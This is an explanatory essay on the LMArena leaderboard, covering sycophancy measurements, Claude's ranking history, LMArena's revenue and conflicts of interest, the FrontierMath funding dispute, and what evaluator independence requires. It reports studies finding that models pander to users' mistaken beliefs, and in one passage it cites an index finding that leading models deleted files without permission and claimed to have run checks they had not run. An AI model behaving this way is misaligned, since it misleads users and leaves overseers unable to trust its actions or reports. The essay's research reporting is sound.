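Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how much 18 models changed their answers to suit the user's apparent beliefs. They wrote 349 claims on a range of subjects and had language models turn them into more than 11,000 prompts in which the user seemed either to believe the claim or to doubt it. The prompts were meant to contain no new evidence, so a model had no good reason to change its answer.

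Other language models estimated how strongly each user and each answer supported the claim, as a probability between 0 and 1. For each claim, the researchers then fitted

log-odds of the answer's support = α + β × log-odds of the user's support

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100, so a model that ignores the user's opinion scores 0. Suppose a model would normally express 50% confidence in a claim, and the user seems 90% sure of it. A model with a score of 28 would express about 65% confidence, and a model with a score of 1 would stay close to 50%.

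Botas and colleagues don't compare their scores with LMArena's, but five of the leading models they tested appear in LMArena's top 40 for 23 July 2026, which the bank MUFG (2026) published.

| Model | Place on LMArena, July 2026 | Pander Score in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30 | 28 |

The higher-ranked models pandered less, but five models are far too few to establish a general rule, and the versions on LMArena may have used different settings. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a Pander Score of 16, might also weaken the pattern. It wasn't on the July list, but its predecessor was 12th.

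Every model, including Claude Fable 5, pandered more when users gave it a task that took a doubtful claim for granted than when they asked about the claim. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19 and GLM-5.2's to 70. LMArena's voters may find this pandering hard to notice if they share the mistaken belief.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a less clear pattern when it measured how far ten models validated users who described conflicts at work or in their personal lives. Gemini 3.1 Pro (eighth on LMArena in July) and GLM 5.1 (29th) were among the most sycophantic, while Claude Opus 4.7 (sixth) and Kimi K2.6 (39th) had lower or moderate scores. A model may take a user's side in an argument without agreeing with false claims, or the reverse.

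Research on accuracy also gives little support to the idea that popular models are generally less reliable. LMArena's own fact checks found that models with more votes were slightly more factual. Giskard, which sells AI testing, warns in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that the highest-ranked models are not necessarily the best at avoiding invented information. Its warning draws on a project that tested 17 models, described in *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025). A later round, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, found no correlation between Arena scores and how well models avoided and recognised bias, while more capable models were better at resisting misinformation.

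More accurate models tend to be less sycophantic. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found a correlation of −0.73 between models' accuracy and their rate of sycophancy. A company with better data and more skilled researchers may make its models both more accurate and less sycophantic.

For the same reason, comparing different companies' models can't show how competition affects any one of them. Claude Fable 5 might have been even more accurate if Anthropic had ignored what people liked. Experiments that change one model's training are more informative. Botas and colleagues cite one by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, published in *Nature* in April 2026, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. LMArena's voters reward warmth, but much less than length, so the ranking gives developers only a weak reason to train for warmth.

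Singh and colleagues came closer to testing LMArena's influence when they trained a small model on the site's data, but their results don't show whether the model became more sycophantic. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on LMArena's votes and another on the same answers with the winners chosen by fact-checkers. They could then compare how often each copy made false claims or gave in to a mistaken user.

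### Claude's changing rank

Anthropic's Claude models have been a standard example of LMArena's failings, but they are also among the models that have done best on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th on 30 April 2025, although Willison used it every day and it was the most used model on OpenRouter that month. Zuckerberg called it "a great model" and cited its low rank as a reason to be careful with benchmarks.

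Fifteen months later, Claude models held the first four places on the July 2026 list. Fable 5 was first, followed by two versions of Opus 4.6 and one of Opus 4.7. Claude v1 had been second in July 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third in July 2024, but no Claude model was in the top five in July 2025.

Claude's low rank in 2025 may mean that voters overlooked a better model because its style was plainer, or that programmers and LMArena's visitors wanted different things. When Willison looked at WebDev Arena in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led by 196 points, which equals a 76% win rate against the runner-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also first there until a Google model overtook it in May 2025. LMArena's voters evidently liked Claude's work when they could see the web pages it built. OpenRouter's customers, many of whom use models to write or run software, may have valued the same ability.

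The later rise has several possible causes. Claude may have improved more than its rivals at the things visitors ask for, or Anthropic may have made it write in a way voters prefer. Visitors may have changed, or begun to ask harder questions on which Claude does well. Changes in LMArena's calculations could also have helped, since style control raised Claude models' ranks when LMArena introduced it in 2024.

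The July list includes some evidence against deliberate tuning. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but its higher-ranked version was only 13th, and Claude Sonnet 5 was 38th. A company that trained mainly for votes would probably have avoided such a drop. But scores near the top are so close that a small change in style or ability could explain the drop, and Anthropic might have cared about votes for one model and not for the next.

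LMArena could distinguish between some of these explanations by having its current visitors compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the models that beat it in April 2025. If Claude now won, the visitors or their prompts must have changed. LMArena could also apply its current calculations to the April 2025 votes and see how far Claude moved.

If neither test explained the rise, researchers would need to compare old and new Claude models' answers to the same prompts. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a free toolkit for measuring the personality of AI models, could help identify changes in tone. Its developers have used it to compare the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. Fact-checkers could assess the answers' accuracy. If voters still preferred the new answers when researchers matched them with old ones of similar length and tone, Claude probably rose because its answers had better content. If the preference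 disappeared and the new answers were no more accurate, Anthropic had probably made Claude more appealing without making it more reliable.

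## Can an evaluator stay independent of the companies it judges?

LMArena sells evaluations to AI companies whose models it ranks, so it has a financial reason to keep them satisfied. No public evidence shows that a customer has bought a better rank. The case against its independence therefore rests mostly on this incentive, and partly on a few rules that limit what the public learns about customers' models.

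### From research project to $100 million a year

When the researchers announced their company in spring 2025, LMArena admitted that it had not "fully worked out the business model", but it knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations to help them develop models faster. In late May, after raising its first $100 million, LMArena promised users a business model "rooted in trust". It opened its paid service, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025.

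| Date | Event | Amount | Valuation of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Seed funding | $100 million | $600 million |
| December 2025 | Annualised revenue | $30 million | – |
| January 2026 | Series A funding | $150 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | Annualised revenue | $100 million | – |
| October 2026 | Series B funding | $200 million | $3.1 billion |

The January figures come from a press release by LMArena (2026), and the October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), a report published on the investment site HedgeCo. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives the May 2025 valuation in its analysis *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*.

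Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its recent pace of sales. When Angelopoulos announced the $100 million figure, LMArena was therefore taking in about $8.3 million a month. It had not yet earned $100 million, and it might not keep up that pace. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), Angelopoulos acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue does not recur automatically as subscription fees would.

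Felicis, the venture firm that co-led the January round, wrote that LMArena was on track to exceed $25 million in revenue by the end of 2025. This was probably an annual pace too, because the service opened in mid-September and would have brought in less than $9 million by the end of the year, even at December's pace.

UC Investments, which manages money for the university where the project began, also co-led the January round. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round in 2025 for Anthropic, two companies whose models LMArena ranks. Those stakes give both firms an interest in how particular models rank, but there is no evidence that either has tried to influence the results.

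### What customers buy, and what LMArena promises

LMArena sells a service called AI Evaluations to businesses, AI laboratories and software developers. Customers receive a detailed analysis of how its users responded to a model, samples of the underlying feedback so they can check it, and a guaranteed delivery date. According to Sacra, the price depends on how many battles, votes and prompts the customer uses. LMArena's voters are unpaid, whereas its rival Mercor charges laboratories $60 to $200 an hour for professionals such as doctors and lawyers to grade answers.

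Felicis reported that the world's leading model developers used the service. Zhang's company profile, *LMArena*, published by the research arm of the venture firm Contrary, names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among the main customers. Zhang's description of what they use includes the free public ranking, so it does not prove that all four have bought AI Evaluations. Sacra infers from LMArena's rapid growth that its early revenue came from a few large customers.

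When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method, reserve a "sizable portion" of its sampling for public and open-source models, keep key datasets public, and offer flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models. It also promised to keep the ranking free and to treat released models equally "regardless of any commercial interest".

These commitments cover LMArena's methods more than its organisation. The announcement describes no outside auditor and no separation between the staff who serve customers and those who run the ranking. LMArena also doesn't promise in the announcement to tell readers which ranked companies pay it.

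Blind voting offers some protection, because an employee who wanted to help a customer could not tell voters which answer to choose. Arena-Rank, the company's public code, also lets outsiders check the calculation. But LMArena decides how often each model appears, which votes to discard, when to retire a model and which version of the list visitors see first. When scores are a few points apart, any of these decisions could change the models' order.

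### Is there evidence of actual bias?

A laboratory that disliked its rank could spend less without having to cancel a subscription. If LMArena's $100 million a year came equally from five laboratories, each would pay $20 million, and LMArena might hesitate to adopt a scoring method that lowered the rank of one of them.

The evaluator would also struggle to favour one large customer without harming another, because a model can only rise in the ranking by passing its rivals. Its fact checks, for example, hurt many of Anthropic's and Google's models and helped some of OpenAI's, so no weighting would have pleased all three companies.

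The large laboratories share an interest in testing models privately and keeping poor results out of the news. If LMArena favoured its customers as a group, smaller developers and the public, who bring in less money or none, would lose out.

Singh and colleagues found that a handful of developers had received far more testing and data than others. This is evidence of unequal treatment, not just of an incentive for it, though LMArena disputes that it gave anyone preference. Their data end in April 2025, almost five months before LMArena began selling AI Evaluations, so payments for that service can't have caused the imbalance. If LMArena disclosed which developers were paying, researchers could repeat the study on data from 2026 and see whether the gap between paying and non-paying developers had grown.

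LMArena also depends on developers for the models themselves. Felicis says people use the site because it gives them free access to the newest and most powerful models, often before their general release. A developer that stopped sending unreleased models would make the site less attractive, even if LMArena could still test the released versions.

Arena's policy on unreleased models still doesn't let readers see how many weaker versions a developer tried, which suits developers. This is an actual limit on what LMArena publishes, not just an incentive, but it applies to every developer, so it doesn't show favouritism towards any of them.

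LMArena has sometimes embarrassed the companies it depends on. It showed some independence when it publicly criticised Meta over Llama 4 Maverick, although others had already accused Meta of manipulation. A case in which only LMArena knew about the problem would be a harder test of that independence.

LMArena has published other unflattering findings. In March 2026, according to its blog, Peter Gostev reported on BullshitBench, which measures whether models object to questions based on nonsense. Across more than 80 models, including some from every major developer, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. The Alignment Index, which LMArena introduced in October, compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions and found that even leading ones deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

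These reports are evidence that LMArena does not suppress all bad news about its suppliers, but they are weaker evidence about how it treats individual customers. The Alignment Index gave some of its highest scores to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so those companies got results to advertise as well as criticism.

LMArena's need for public interest creates another conflict. More visitors mean more votes, and the company charges customers by volume. Laboratories have more reason to pay for evaluations if the public ranking is famous. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the ranking when they launch models, which gives LMArena free publicity. The business benefits from a list with a clear winner and frequent changes at the top, even when the leading models are practically tied.

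The evidence that this has affected the ranking is mixed. The raw rank that LMArena introduced in November 2025 is easier to publicize than a shared first place. But LMArena also showed the rank spread beside it, which a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to do.

LMArena faces little direct competition. Yupp, another startup that asked the public to compare models, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. The Next Web concludes that LMArena has no direct competitor left, although Scale AI runs a rival leaderboard. Having few competitors makes it easier for LMArena to refuse a customer's demands, since a laboratory can't easily get the same publicity elsewhere, but it also gives LMArena less reason to worry about losing dissatisfied readers.

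### Training models to do well in its own contest

Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that LMArena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. Those three companies supply human judgements that developers use to improve their models, so the comparison suggests that LMArena's votes are valuable for training models as well as measuring them.

In October 2026, LMArena showed that it can improve the models it ranks. It trained FLUX.2-dev, an image model with downloadable weights, on 5 million votes from its site, combined with scores for meeting explicit criteria. The resulting model reached second place on LMArena's live text-to-image ranking. The same approach lifted another model, Ideogram 4, above every open-source model on the public list.

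In November, the company described a different method, in which AI agents try out an application and their judgements serve as the reward for training. The method raised the model's score by 50 Arena points, which means it would win about 57% of its battles against the earlier version.

LMArena trained the image model for a contest it also runs, using far more votes than it has released to everyone else. Voters may well have preferred the model's pictures, and if so the model deserved its place. But the arrangement still raises a concern about independence, as it would if a school set an exam and coached some of the candidates, even if it marked every paper fairly.

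The experiment also bears on LMArena's dispute with Singh and colleagues about unequal access to data. LMArena had objected that no people judged the answers in the Singh team's training experiment, but LMArena's own result comes from live human votes. Although that result concerns images rather than text, and the explicit criteria also contributed to it, it makes the value of the data harder to dismiss.

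If laboratories could buy enough of these votes, they could pay for a higher rank without LMArena altering any results. In January 2026, LMArena reported that its first paid product had created "huge demand" for "diverse, fresh, and expert-level data", among other things. The product's launch announcement had mentioned only representative samples for checking an evaluation. There is no public evidence that a customer has used purchased votes to raise its rank.

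### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Fixed tests can create similar conflicts. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days to solve. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had supported the project until around then, in a revised version of its paper.

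OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the company's role. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

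Epoch AI later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. As a safeguard, Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 of them so that it could compare a model's results on those with its results on the rest. A much lower score on the withheld set would suggest that the developer had used the solutions it could see.

When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because its announced result was for an earlier version of o3, possibly run with more computing power, and Epoch AI had since changed the set of problems. As with Llama 4 Maverick, though, people who relied on the advertised score would have expected too much from the model they could use.

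OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to its problems, and both facts were disclosed late, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on them. It had most of the questions and answers in advance, which in one respect put it in a stronger position than a laboratory paying LMArena. But a FrontierMath answer is right or wrong, so a model couldn't gain marks with a friendly tone.

Withholding part of a test helps, but may not make the scores more useful to everyone. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of consumers. When the evaluator kept its questions and their weighting private, scores matched consumers' satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks but less closely on a few. The researchers present these results as hypotheses to test because they chose many of the market's rules themselves.

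### What independence would require

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation by whether evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developers they assess or from whoever supplies the resources for testing. Evaluators also need to be able to run and repeat their tests, and to be stable enough to continue over time. The researchers treat all of these as necessary, since an evaluator may have the equipment it needs but not the freedom to publish, or may have both and later lose the equipment.

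Their framework examines four things:

- **Power:** who decides what to test and how, and who controls the computers, data, money and models.
- **Access:** the terms on which others provide those resources, including time limits and restrictions on publication.
- **Adequacy:** whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and fits the setting it is supposed to inform.
- **Independence:** whether the evaluator can choose its subjects, publish its results, keep going and test harshly without needing anyone's approval.

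Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects and to joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Among the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control its resources achieved at most partial independence. The framework's criteria show where LMArena is strong and where it relies on others, though the paper does not assess the company.

LMArena has a good deal of power over the design of its evaluation because it chooses the voting rules and statistical methods, although visitors supply the prompts. It also has resources of its own. Under the researchers' rules, an evaluator controls a resource if a provider can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, so the $450 million LMArena has raised from investors would probably qualify. Its sales to laboratories are less secure because the companies it ranks can stop buying, and its access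 to unreleased models is even less secure.

Whether LMArena's test is adequate depends on what a reader wants to know. LMArena can put any kind of question to a model and collect thousands of judgements, which is enough to measure its visitors' preferences. A hospital choosing software to summarise patients' records would need a test that resembles that work, with judges who can recognise a dangerous omission.

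The questions about independence have different answers for released and unreleased models:

| Can LMArena … | Released models | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| choose what to test? | Largely, if it can get access | No, developers choose what to submit |
| publish the results? | Yes | No, it shares them privately |
| keep testing new versions? | Yes, while its money and access last | Only if developers keep submitting them |
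| test harshly without risking access? | Partly, since it has published criticism | Not securely, since developers can stop submitting |

By these criteria, LMArena is fairly independent when it publishes results on released models. Its private testing is closer to a consulting service, because the developer chooses the models and receives the findings. Doing both is a problem because the private work influences which models reach the public list.

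Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they sell services to the companies they assess. They cite minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum proposed in 2025, which cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal when an evaluator has a conflict. LMArena charges by volume and earns no bonus when a customer's model wins, which avoids an obvious form of the pay problem. Recusal would hardly work for LMArena, because removing its customers' models could empty the top of the ranking.

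LMArena could instead name its paying customers and give an outside auditor access to all its votes, private tests and sales contracts. The auditor could check whether customers' models appear in more battles than comparable models from other developers, and whether LMArena discards a larger share of the votes against customers' models. It could also check whether developers who bought data went on to gain more points than those who did not.
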